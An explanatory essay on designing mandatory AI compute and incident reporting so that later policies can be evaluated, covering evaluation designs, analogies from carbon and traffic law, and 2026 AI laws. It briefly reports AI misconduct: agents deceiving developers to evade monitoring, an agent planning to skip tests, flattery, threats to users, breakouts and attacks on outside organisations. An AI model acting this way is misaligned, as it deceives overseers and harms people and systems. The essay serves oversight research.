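# Designing mandatory reporting of AI training compute and incidents so that policies can later be evaluated

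## What the reports are for and why collection must start early

Mandatory reporting laws for artificial intelligence (AI) require the companies that build the most capable models to give public authorities information such as how much computing power they used to train a model and whether any incidents occurred, meaning occasions on which an AI system did harm or came close to it. Authorities may use the reports to stop an attack that is under way, to prove that a company broke the law, or to learn a few years later whether a new rule or a pause in development made any difference. The last use places the heaviest demands on what companies record and when they start recording it.

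Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. Laws set thresholds at totals such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and 30,000 such chips would take about 39 days. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above a legal threshold, and few companies have. Compute is a crude measure of how dangerous a model is. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) acknowledge this in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, but argue that thresholds in compute or cost may be the only workable substitute until government agencies can evaluate the models well themselves.

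"Serious incident" is the general term for an event grave enough that a company must report it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares legal definitions of the term and finds that they differ on whether to include harm that has not happened yet. The EU's AI Act counts harm that has occurred, such as a death, while California's law also counts some cases in which a model deceives its own developer to evade monitoring. If an agent did this and hurt nobody, the incident could appear in California's records but not in the EU's.

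### What a causal claim needs

Suppose that frontier developers together have ten serious incidents a month in the year after a law takes effect, and that they report every one. The effect of the law is a difference:

effect = incidents with the law − incidents the same developers would have had without it

The last number is the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, because the law did take effect, and it cannot be worked out from more detail about the ten. Researchers have to estimate it, usually from the same developers during an earlier period with comparable data (a baseline period) or from developers, models or activities that the law did not affect (a comparison group).

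If the duty to report begins on the same day as the law, evaluators know only that developers had ten incidents a month afterwards. That could be a fall from thirty, no change, or a rise from three. One earlier figure would not settle whether the law worked. If developers had five incidents a month in the year before, the rise to ten would look like a failure of the law, but it would have happened without the law if incidents were already doubling every year. Seeing a trend takes data from several earlier periods, and in an industry growing this fast, the trend may well be larger than any effect of the law.

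A comparison group cannot fully make up for starting collection late. Researchers could compare developers covered by the law with developers outside it, but a difference between the two groups might predate the law, and only earlier data would show whether it did.

California faces the problem now. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law, as a way of generating evidence for later policies. Some of those policies have already been proposed. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing, and powers to order emergency shutdowns and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). None of these proposals is law yet (Wiblin, *California has a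 solid plan to stop rogue AI*), and the legislature returns on 7 December.

If the wider reporting and the new controls start together, the newly reportable incidents will have no baseline, and nobody will be able to tell how many of them the testing prevented. Wiblin describes the cap as a limit on the computing power that a company may devote to having AIs do AI research, so judging it would also require figures for that use of compute from before the limit. The incidents that SB 53 already covers can be compared before and after the controls start, provided that the state keeps counting them under the old definition alongside the new one.

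### Why records rebuilt afterwards are poor

If developers are asked only later what happened before the law, some of the records will be gone. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what an investigator needs after an incident with an agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a browser. This includes activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools, and the paper recommends that developers retain such material for investigators. Public incident databases usually lack the sensitive parts, such as the agent's written reasoning, which sometimes contains the evidence. In one evaluation at OpenAI, for example, an agent's reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping tests. Logs also contain users' data, so a company with no duty to keep them has a legitimate reason to delete them.

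Even the developer may struggle to find a cause without good records. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI suspected that several training changes that had each looked beneficial had together caused the problem. Nobody could test that explanation two years later without a record of which changes went into which version.

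When logs don't cover an event, investigators have to rely on memory. An engineer who has to say in 2027 how often agents left their test environment in 2025 will probably remember the dramatic cases and misdate the rest. Dates can also be inconsistent in reports filed promptly. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's draft template does not define an incident's "end date", so one company might enter the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped. One approach they cite is to have reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

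Selection bias is probably worse than either, because the missing records are not a random sample. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, where an opposing lawyer may find them. They also cite Bing Chat, Microsoft's 2023 web assistant, which sometimes threatened users. Microsoft patched it and never published a report on the episode. A baseline built from what companies chose to write down will include too few incidents, so the first year of mandatory reporting will look like a surge in incidents.

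### The reporting identity

Even a complete set of reports is not a count of incidents. The two are linked by an identity:

reported incidents = exposure × incident rate × reporting share

Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could occur. A developer whose agents worked 2 million hours in a quarter has an exposure of 2 million agent-hours. The incident rate is the number of true incidents per unit of exposure. At a rate of 5 per million agent-hours, this developer would have 10 incidents in the quarter. The reporting share is the fraction of true incidents that the developer both detects and reports. If it detects and reports 6 of the 10, the share is 0.6 and the authority receives 6 reports.

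Lawmakers who pass a safety rule mostly want to lower the incident rate, but the authority sees only the number of reports. Suppose that after the rule the agents work 4 million hours, the incident rate halves to 2.5 per million hours, and the share of incidents reported rises to 0.9 because staff have become used to filing. The authority now receives 9 reports, 50% more than before, even though the incident rate has halved. To recover the rate, someone has to divide the number of reports by exposure (the hours worked) and by the reporting share. Developers can count exposure if they set out to. The share is harder to estimate because that requires finding incidents that the company missed or kept quiet about.

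There is some evidence on the share of incidents that companies detect. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues (2025) of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. A company that relied only on such monitors might have missed those incidents. The true share missed could be larger, because the analysis covers only incidents that somebody noticed.

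*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) records strong interest among government users in even a lower bound on how common incidents are. Dividing the number of reports by exposure gives such a bound, because the share of incidents reported cannot exceed one. In the example, the bound before the rule is 3 incidents per million agent-hours, and the true rate is 5. But a lower bound on the rate is weak evidence of how much the rate has changed. After the rule, the bound falls by a quarter, to 2.25, while the true rate falls by half.

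The identity also requires everyone to count incidents the same way. Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether a failure that recurs, or a model that harms many people across many deployments, counts as one incident or hundreds. A developer that switches conventions can change its incident rate a hundredfold without changing the model.

### Four purposes that pull apart

Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus on what incident reports are for. Some frameworks are meant to explain causes, while others are meant only to flag events that deserve investigation. Separating four purposes is useful because each needs different data.

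| Purpose | What the authority does with a report | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency response | Contains the harm | First facts within hours or days, even if some prove wrong |
| Enforcement | Decides whether a company broke the law | A named company, exact dates, preserved evidence |
| Shared learning | Helps other developers avoid the same failure | A candid account of causes, including near misses |
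| Evaluation | Estimates what a policy changed | Stable definitions, exposure, and entries for months in which nothing happened |

Short deadlines make reports less complete. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest, and few companies will know the cause of a failure by then. Reporting in stages eases this problem. The European Commission's template includes little about causes in the initial report and leaves the root cause to a final report. An evaluator can use these reports as long as the authority keeps both reports and their dates.

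Candour and enforcement are harder to reconcile. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points to aviation, where confidential reporting helps the whole industry learn by reducing the fear of reputational damage, but adds that accountability will likely need some government intervention. Wiblin reports that California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over attacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company that expects its reports to be used in court will file as few as the law allows, which lowers the reporting share and makes the data unreliable for every other purpose.

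Some good regulatory practices can make policies harder to evaluate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises authorities to begin with a narrow set of reportable harms and to review the criteria often as new risks appear. This is a sensible way to learn, but each revision may make earlier and later data hard to compare. The report also raises the possibility of exempting developers from mandatory requirements if they test their models sufficiently before release and publish a summary. If careful developers take the exemption, they will be missing from the data, which will then make the industry look worse than it is.

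Bommasani and colleagues also count it as an advantage that companies bear reporting costs only when an adverse event occurs. This saves money by leaving out data on exposure. A company with no incidents files nothing, so the authority cannot tell whether its systems were safe, unused, or unmonitored that quarter. An evaluator needs a short periodic return from every developer, including those with no incidents. Bommasani and colleagues describe the system as a complement to randomised trials and large-scale studies, not a substitute.

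### The dispute over evidence

Researchers disagree about whether governments should collect evidence before they regulate AI or regulate in order to collect it. Both sides start from the "evidence dilemma", a term used in an international expert report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Early measures based on thin evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared, possibly until it is too late to act.

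Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should generate the evidence it lacks, through public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of adverse events. The case is strongest where mistakes would be hard to reverse. Early design choices tend to persist, and the science of testing models is immature, so a government that fixes detailed rules now may be stuck with the wrong ones. On this view, information should come first because it improves every later decision. The evidence need not come from harm that has already happened. They also count modelling, simulation and historical comparison, and observe that people can predict the harm from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode.

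Casper and colleagues were replying to the essay *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), in which Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wanted risks to meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues' best argument is that existing evidence is a biased sample of the risks. Companies disclose selectively, diffuse social harms are hard to measure, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it. A high standard therefore leads governments to neglect certain risks systematically. Tobacco and fossil fuel interests exploited this by calling for more proof to delay regulation. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a related hazard, information capture, in which regulated firms gain control over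 a decision through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit.

They respond by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers carry out their work. Limited understanding can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require documentation sooner. The fifteen process rules they propose include registration of frontier models, records of compute use and timely incident reports. When they checked seven jurisdictions in February 2025, they credited two with incident reporting and none with a full duty to document compute.

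The two camps want much the same thing on reporting. They disagree about how much evidence a government should need before it restricts what developers do, and the answer depends on whether one is more worried about restricting too early or too late. Casper and colleagues seem right that ignorance is a reason for reporting rather than against it, though they are a little quick to treat the cost as paperwork. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years.

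Reporting may also change what it measures. Casper and colleagues expect developers to behave more carefully once courts and the public can inspect their documents. If so, a baseline collected under a reporting duty reflects conditions with reporting alone, rather than with no policy at all, and a later comparison will estimate what the next rule added to the effect of reporting.

The call for a baseline could become another reason for delay. Wiblin thinks limits on recursive self-improvement have to be in place within three to nine months to be of much use, which leaves no time to collect two years of clean data first. It is sensible to start the reporting while legislators are still debating other measures, since even a few months of records under fixed definitions would be useful. If the danger is too urgent even for that, a government can act anyway and accept a weaker estimate of the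 policy's effect.

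## Choosing the comparison before writing the reporting form

Officials can choose the fields on a reporting form more reliably by starting with a question that somebody will want answered and working backwards to the data it requires. They tend instead to list whatever seems relevant to safety. Even if they start collecting reports early, a researcher may find years later that one missing date rules out the only workable comparison.

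Take compulsory independent testing, one of the measures proposed in California. To ask whether it works, a researcher has to write down:

- the policy: outside testers examine a model before release, from a known date;
- the unit: a model version, not a company;
- the outcome: serious incidents per million agent-hours in the 90 days after release;
- the period: versions released in the two years before that date and the two years after;
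- the comparison group: versions that the same developers use only internally, supposing that the law exempts them.

Most of the form follows from this list. If developers report one total for all their models, nobody can separate tested versions from untested ones, so incidents and agent-hours both need a version identifier. The form has to record when an incident happened as well as when it was filed, because a March incident reported in May may otherwise be counted on the wrong side of the start date. The comparison group is the easiest item to forget. The exempt versions can serve as that group only if developers report on them too, even though the testing duty does not apply to them.

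Three designs cover most of the questions that reports could answer without changes to the law itself. (Designs that rely on a legal threshold or on random assignment need lawmakers to write the rule with the study in mind.)

### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series compares a group with its own past. Researchers fit a trend to the outcome before the policy starts, extend that trend past the start date and treat the extension as the counterfactual. The design suits a law that covers every developer at once because it does not require a comparison group.

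Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini's *Corrigendum* (2020) gives the standard model as

Y_t = β0 + β1·T + β2·X_t + β3·(T − T0)·X_t

Y_t is the outcome in month t, such as incidents per million agent-hours. T counts the months since the series began, T0 is the month the policy starts, and X_t is 0 before the policy and 1 after it. β0 is the starting level and β1 is the monthly trend before the policy. β2 is the jump when the policy starts, and β3 is the change in the monthly trend from then on.

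The corrigendum was necessary because the original tutorial, *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016), printed the last term as T·X_t. Suppose that a law begins in month 24, causes no immediate jump, and then lowers the incident rate by a further 1 each month relative to the old trend. The corrected formula gives a β2 of 0, but the original gives 24, which a reader would mistake for a large jump in the incident rate when the law began.

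The tutorial's worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. The data cover 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, with 600 to 1,100 a month. Earlier evidence suggested that the heart risks of passive smoking disappear quickly, so the researchers assumed an immediate change in level and no change in slope. After adjusting for season and extra random variation, they estimated that admissions fell by about 11.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 5% to 16%.

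All this assumes that the old trend would have continued without the policy. That assumption can fail if another event happens in the same month or if recording changes. Italian hospitals had been adopting a new blood test for heart damage since 2000, and Lopez Bernal and colleagues list it as a possible source of error because it could change how many coronary events doctors diagnosed. A developer that installs better monitoring software in the month a law starts would create the same problem. Frontier developers also release new models often, and each release may change the trend.

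Researchers can partly test the assumption by running the same model on an outcome that the policy should not affect, such as ordinary service outages, and seeing whether that jumps too. They should also check whether the errors in neighbouring months resemble each other, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise choosing the expected shape of the effect in advance, because picking whichever shape fits best makes it more likely that random variation will be mistaken for an effect.

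They set no minimum number of months, because the number needed depends on how noisy the data are and how large the effect is. *Impact of Beijing healthcare reform on the curative care expenditure of outpatients* cites a rule of at least eight periods before and after a change, and uses 15 months before the reform and 21 after. For rare events, the number of incidents matters more than the number of months. At ten incidents a month, the year before a law would contain about 120 incidents. Comparing that year with the year after, researchers could not distinguish a fall of less than about a quarter from no change, even if the counts varied only by chance and there were no trend to estimate.

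The design therefore works best for large and fast effects. As Abadie (2021) notes in *Using Synthetic Controls*, too much else happens over several years. The extended trend then no longer gives a believable estimate of what would have happened without the policy.

### Difference-in-differences and the event study

If some developers, models or states escape the policy, researchers can use them to remove whatever happened to everybody:

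effect = (covered group after − covered group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

The design requires parallel trends, meaning that without the policy the covered group would have changed by as much as the comparison group did. The two groups can start at different levels.

Researchers can assume that, without the law, incidents at covered developers would have risen by the same number as at comparison developers, or by the same proportion. In a fast-growing industry, these assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that incidents rise from 10 to 15 a quarter at covered developers and from 4 to 8 at comparison developers. If the covered group would otherwise have risen by 4, the law seems to have added one incident. If it would otherwise have doubled, it would have had 20 incidents, so the law seems to have prevented 5 of them. Researchers have to choose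 between these assumptions before they see the results. Proportional change is probably the better default when activity itself is multiplying, and researchers usually measure it by taking logarithms of the outcome.

An event study estimates the difference separately for each period before and after the start:

Y_it = α_t + η_i + Σ β_e·D_it(e) + ε_it

Here α_t captures anything that affects every unit in period t, η_i captures lasting differences between units, and ε_it is noise. D_it(e) equals 1 when unit i is e periods away from its own start date, and 0 otherwise. Researchers leave out e = −1, the last period before the policy, so each β_e measures how much the gap between the groups differs from the gap in that period. The values from β_0 onwards show the effect over time, including whether it grows or fades.

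*Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) notes that the estimates for periods before the policy started should be zero if the trends are parallel. Estimates clearly different from zero suggest that the groups were already diverging, or that developers were reacting to the policy in advance.

Passing the test for parallel trends is weaker evidence than it looks. *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (2025) distinguishes an assumption that trends are parallel in every period from one that requires this only after the policy begins. Data from before the policy can contradict the first assumption but cannot directly test the second, which is enough to estimate an effect if some units never come under the policy. With only a handful of developers, the pre-policy estimates will also be so imprecise that groups could diverge a good deal and still pass.

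*Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) warns that if start dates are staggered and a policy's effect varies between groups, the ordinary regression can produce non-zero early values even when trends are parallel. Newer methods avoid this by estimating the counterfactual only from units that the policy does not yet cover. They need a start date for every unit, which will matter if US states adopt AI laws one after another.

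Computing a policy's effect requires data from one period before the policy and one after, for both groups. Testing for parallel trends requires data from at least two periods before the policy, and the carbon and traffic studies below each use four or more.

### Synthetic control

Sometimes the event affects a single unit, as when one company stops training. No other company may resemble it closely, but a mixture of several might. A synthetic control is a weighted average of unaffected units, known as the donor pool:

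estimated effect in period t = Y_1t − Σ w_j·Y_jt

Y_1t is the outcome for the affected unit, Y_jt the outcome for donor j, and w_j that donor's weight. The weights cannot be negative and must add to one. A computer chooses them so that the mixture matches the affected unit as closely as possible before the event, both in past outcomes and in other characteristics that help predict them.

Abadie, who helped develop the method, illustrates it with German reunification in 1990. The best match for West Germany was a mixture of 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands. After 1990, West German income per head fell below that of the mixture.

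The assumption is that a mixture of donors that tracked the unit before the event would have kept tracking it without the event. This fails if a donor adopts a similar policy or if the event affects the donors too. AI developers compete for the same customers, so when one withdraws a product, its rivals may gain users and have more incidents as a result. Also, no average of smaller developers can match the largest one in total incidents, although incidents per agent-hour might be comparable.

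Two checks are standard. In backdating, researchers pretend the event happened earlier and see whether a false effect appears. When Abadie moved reunification to 1980, the mixture still followed West Germany closely until about 1990, when a gap opened. In the leave-one-out test, researchers drop each donor in turn. The German estimate stayed negative every time, so it did not depend on any one country.

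Synthetic control needs a long baseline. If the match is good, the estimate's potential bias shrinks as the number of earlier periods grows, but with few periods even a perfect match may be due to chance. The German data begin in 1960, thirty years before the event. Few AI developers could supply even thirty comparable quarters, and the oldest of those would describe a very different industry. For the next few years, synthetic control is likely to be the hardest of these designs to use well. However, researchers can publish the weights before anyone knows the outcome, which prevents them from adjusting the weights to get a preferred answer.

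| Design | Fields the reports need | Comparison and baseline | Main check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interrupted time series | Incident date; monthly exposure; exact start of the policy; dates of any change in definitions or monitoring | No other group; at least eight periods on each side as a rough guide, more if incidents are rare | An outcome that the policy should not affect |
| Difference-in-differences with event study | All of the above, plus stable identifiers for developers and model versions, and the date on which the policy covered each | The same reports from units outside the policy; preferably four or more earlier periods | Estimates near zero before the start |
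| Synthetic control | All of the above, plus each developer's compute, users and agent-hours before the event, and any similar measures it adopted | Several unaffected developers; a long baseline with few changes in definition | Backdating; leaving out one donor at a time |

### Emissions data that predated a disclosure law

In 2013 the UK began requiring listed UK companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Industrial plants across Europe were already reporting their emissions to the EU Emissions Trading System, which requires operators to have allowances to cover them. Accredited outside verifiers checked these plant figures, and the register was public.

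Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, traced each plant to its ultimate owner and added up emissions by company for 2009 to 2018. They compared 24 UK firms with about a hundred listed firms elsewhere in Europe. After the disclosure mandate, the UK firms cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others. In the event study, the gap between the two groups was stable and close to zero in the three years before the mandate.

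It also shows a pattern that is not visible in the average: the UK firms' emissions fell at once and stayed lower for the first two years, then the two groups converged again. An evaluation that stopped after two years would have missed the convergence.

The 8% estimate is sensitive to how plant closures are treated. Downar and colleagues left out plants that shut down temporarily or permanently because they thought disclosure was unlikely to be the reason. Counting temporary closures as a response to the rule raises the estimated cut to about 15–19%, and adding permanent closures raises it to 22–26%. An earlier version (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2020) estimated a 14–18% cut and a 9% rise in production costs, whereas the published version found no significant change in costs. The direction of the result looks fairly secure, but its size looks much less so. Since every affected firm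 was in one country, anything else that hit listed UK firms in 2013 would look like an effect of disclosure.

The main analysis removes one such event by excluding energy plants, because the UK introduced an extra carbon charge on electricity producers in the same year. This was possible because the register recorded each plant and its sector. A register of company totals would have mixed the effects of the two policies. For AI, the equivalent is to record compute and incidents by training run and model version. Closures matter too, so if a developer withdraws a model after a new rule, evaluators need the date and the reason. Otherwise they will face the same kind of choice as the one between 8% and 26%.

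Evaluating a reporting rule is harder without an earlier register. According to Downar and colleagues, researchers studying a rule that required large US facilities to report emissions had to estimate the facilities' emissions from before the rule. Another study of the UK rule used voluntary disclosures and private estimates.

### A census of fatal crashes

The carbon researchers knew which law they were studying when they assembled their data. But the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), a US database of fatal road crashes, has been useful for studying laws that nobody had in mind when it began operating in 1975. NHTSA's *Fatality Analysis Reporting System*, the US road safety agency's description of the database, defines a qualifying crash as one on a public road that kills somebody within 30 days. The agency pays a body in each state to supply data on every such crash, so the database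 is a full count rather than a sample. NHTSA's *Fatality Analysis Reporting System Analytical User's Manual* (2025) covers the data from 1975 to 2023 in a single document, so a researcher can look up what a field meant decades ago.

Colorado and Washington legalised recreational cannabis in 2012, and 24 states had done so by 2024. Acosta and Alvarado (2026), in *Recreational Cannabis Legalization and Traffic Fatality Rates in the United States, 2005-2024*, compared them with the 26 states that had not. They divided the deaths in FARS by miles driven, which a different agency publishes, and used data from states and years without legalisation to estimate what each state's death rate would have been had it not legalised. The death rate was about 4.2% higher than predicted in the year of legalisation and 6.1% higher four years later. Trends over the four years before legalisation did not differ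 significantly in a joint test.

These estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the fourth year runs from under 1% to nearly 12%. Counting from the opening of cannabis shops instead gives a rise close to zero in the first year, and the effects over the whole period are not jointly significant. The paper infers that the change in law and in public attitudes mattered more than the shops did, but the pattern would look similar if legalising states had begun to differ from the rest for some other reason at about the same time.

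The paper is also unclear about which date it uses for each law. According to the methods section, the main analysis uses the year a law took effect. Later, the paper treats that year as an alternative to the year the law was passed, and reports that using it weakens some estimates until they are no longer significant. An AI register should record separately when a legislature passed a rule, when the rule took effect and when a developer changed its practice.

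Detailed fields helped an earlier study of texting-while-driving bans. FARS records how many vehicles and people each crash involved, so Abouk and Adams (2013), in *Texting Bans and Fatal Accidents on Roadways*, could focus on crashes with one vehicle and one occupant. Conversable Economist's *Does Banning Texts While Driving Work* (2013) explains that a ban's effect is harder to see in crashes between several drivers because they usually have several causes. Single-vehicle, single-occupant crashes fell moderately where the ban covered all drivers and police could stop a driver solely for texting. Crashes less likely to involve texting, including those with several vehicles, did not fall significantly, so a general improvement in road safety is a less likely explanation.

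The reduction lasted only for the first few months after states announced their bans, according to UWM, the university where both economists worked. Annual totals would have combined the drop and the rebound into one small number. For the same reason, AI incident reports need dates that are precise to at least the month. They also need enough detail to identify the kind of incident that a given rule is supposed to prevent.

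### Candidate experiments from 2026

AI has no register comparable to FARS, but 2026 brought several abrupt changes that researchers might study if developers kept the right records.

Two of them were pauses in reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and its developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for deployment for two weeks, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated workspaces where a model practises, for several weeks.

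For the OpenAI pause, researchers would need the hour when each run stopped and restarted, and daily compute broken down by purpose. Without the breakdown, they could not tell whether training slowed or the chips moved to other work. They would also need weekly counts of incidents and agent-hours for some months before and after the pause, and a dated list of the safeguards OpenAI added during that period. Without that list, they might credit the pause with the effects of a new safeguard.

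Anthropic's pause could support a comparison within the company between the environments that stopped and those that presumably kept running. The comparison would require incident and exposure records for each environment, along with each one's risk rating from before the pause. Because the environments that stopped were by definition the more dangerous ones, evaluators would also need a long baseline to check whether incident rates in the two groups had been following parallel trends.

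Comparing one company with the other probably won't work, because both were tightening their controls during the same summer and neither shows what would have happened without a pause. There are also only about four weeks between the end of one pause and the start of the next. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause other training and tool use by its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

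Texas's pause on approvals for connecting data centres to the power grid is more promising in one respect, because the reason for it presumably had little to do with any developer's incident record. Researchers could compare projects that had approval when the pause began with similar ones still waiting. They would need application and approval dates, the planned and actual power of each site, and the compute each developer used there. They would also need each developer's total compute across all sites, because a developer whose site is delayed may train elsewhere. The effect on training could take years to appear, since a delayed site might not have opened until 2028 even without the pause. Abadie suggests using leading indicators in such cases, and planned capacity is a reasonable one.

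Chip buyers stockpile when they expect an export restriction, so a study that starts on the effective date will have a distorted baseline. Abadie's remedy is to start the analysis before anyone could have reacted, which requires the announcement date and shipment data from before that starting point. A study would also need the number and type of chips each developer owns or rents, by country and quarter, and how much compute the developer uses from them. Countries outside the rule are an imperfect comparison, because chips that exporters can't sell in restricted countries may go to these countries instead and raise supply there.

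On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, though the duties had applied for a year. A study comparing incidents before and after that date would therefore estimate the effect of adding enforcement to existing duties, not the effect of the whole Act. It would need data on incidents and exposure, by region and model version, from well before August 2025, when the duties began. Comparing Europe with other places works only if developers use different model versions or safeguards there. If they apply the same safeguards everywhere, the law also protects users in the comparison group, and the estimated effect shrinks towards zero even if the law is working.

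### Why a pause after an incident is a poor experiment

OpenAI's August pause followed a July attack on Hugging Face by its own agents, and Anthropic's followed its disclosure that Claude models had breached three organisations during tests. Such pauses may be wise, but their effects are hard to measure because the events that caused them also predict what happens next.

Part of the problem is regression to the mean. Suppose a developer has a constant underlying rate of four serious incidents a month, but by chance has two in some months and seven in others. It pauses after any month with eight or more, which would happen about one month in twenty. Those months average between eight and nine incidents, and the month after will average four whether the developer pauses or not. A simple before-and-after comparison would make it look as if the pause had cut incidents by more than half, although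 it had no effect.

Other biases can run the opposite way and make a useful pause look like a failure. A developer may pause because it has built a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers, and that model will still be more dangerous than most when training resumes. Staff who have recently lived through a serious incident will also look harder for the next one, so a larger share of incidents gets reported.

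Exposure also falls while a company's agents are stopped. The informative comparison is therefore between the incident rate after work resumes and a baseline rate that covers many ordinary months as well as the month that caused the alarm.

If developers report their decisions about pausing as well as their incidents, evaluators can make better comparisons. The most useful would be between incidents that led to a pause and incidents of similar severity after which a developer considered a pause and decided against it. Both groups would involve a bad month and heightened attention, so later differences between them are more likely to come from the pause. This wouldn't be a clean experiment, since developers had some reason for choosing differently, but it would be far better than comparing the month before a pause with the month after. The form would need only three more fields: the date the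 developer considered a pause, what it decided, and why.

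## What current laws require developers to report about incidents

By December 2026, two laws, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, required frontier developers to report serious incidents. Reporting duties under New York's RAISE Act begin on 1 January 2027, and those under Illinois's SB 315 begin a year later. All four laws define incidents so narrowly that some of the best-known incidents of 2026 may not qualify. None is known to require developers to report agent-hours or user numbers, which could be used to calculate incident rates.

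### Three state laws with one definition

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. As the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains, it applies to frontier developers, with the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. All of them must report "critical safety incidents", which take four forms:

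- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute, as published on the legal research site CounselStack, requires a reporting form with four fields: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more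 later may amend its report but does not have to.

From 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed since its previous report, whenever they happened. If the office falls behind, some incidents from one year will appear in the next year's total, and a researcher comparing the two years will partly be measuring the backlog. Counting incidents by the date they occurred would fix this.

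Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, large developers also send the office confidential summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Among the known requirements of these laws, this is the closest to the periodic return that evaluators need from every developer. However, the summaries need not include a count of agent-hours, and those on different schedules will be hard to compare.

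New York has adopted California's definition of an incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied incidents to much larger harms, of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that Illinois's definition is essentially the same as California's, and that New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident rather than 15 days. Illinois developers will report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent.

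Sources disagree about when Illinois's incident-reporting duty starts. Fischer and Presta say that SB 315 takes effect at the beginning of 2027. According to the National Law Review, only annual disclosure statements (who owns the company and whom to contact) and a ban on false statements start on 1 January 2027, while incident reporting and independent audits start on 1 January 2028. The second account is more detailed and probably right, and it would explain the 2027 date in the first.

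The laws' staggered start dates (2026, 2027 and 2028) are not much use for a difference-in-differences analysis, because all three laws cover much the same handful of companies and leave no obvious comparison group among frontier developers. The overlap does allow a cross-check from 2028, when the same incident should be reported to three state governments. An incident reported to only two would be evidence of under-reporting. The states would need a shared incident number to match the reports reliably.

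### Federal bills and voluntary practices

Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts, in which agents escape their test environment. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from 23 July 2026, would require incident reporting under a single national standard, with a 24-hour deadline for critical incidents. It had not become law by the end of November. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from the same day, would also require developers to preserve forensic records, which would help researchers reconstruct incidents.

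On 16 October, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance with ten practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation, including how to report them, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

A national standard could interrupt California's incident records just as they become long enough to use. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate an equivalent federal rule, and developers can then meet the state's incident reporting duty by following that rule, even if it doesn't require reports to California. The state's incident count could then fall to zero because developers were reporting elsewhere. Congress or the state could prevent this by requiring developers to keep sending copies to California.

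### Two duties in the EU

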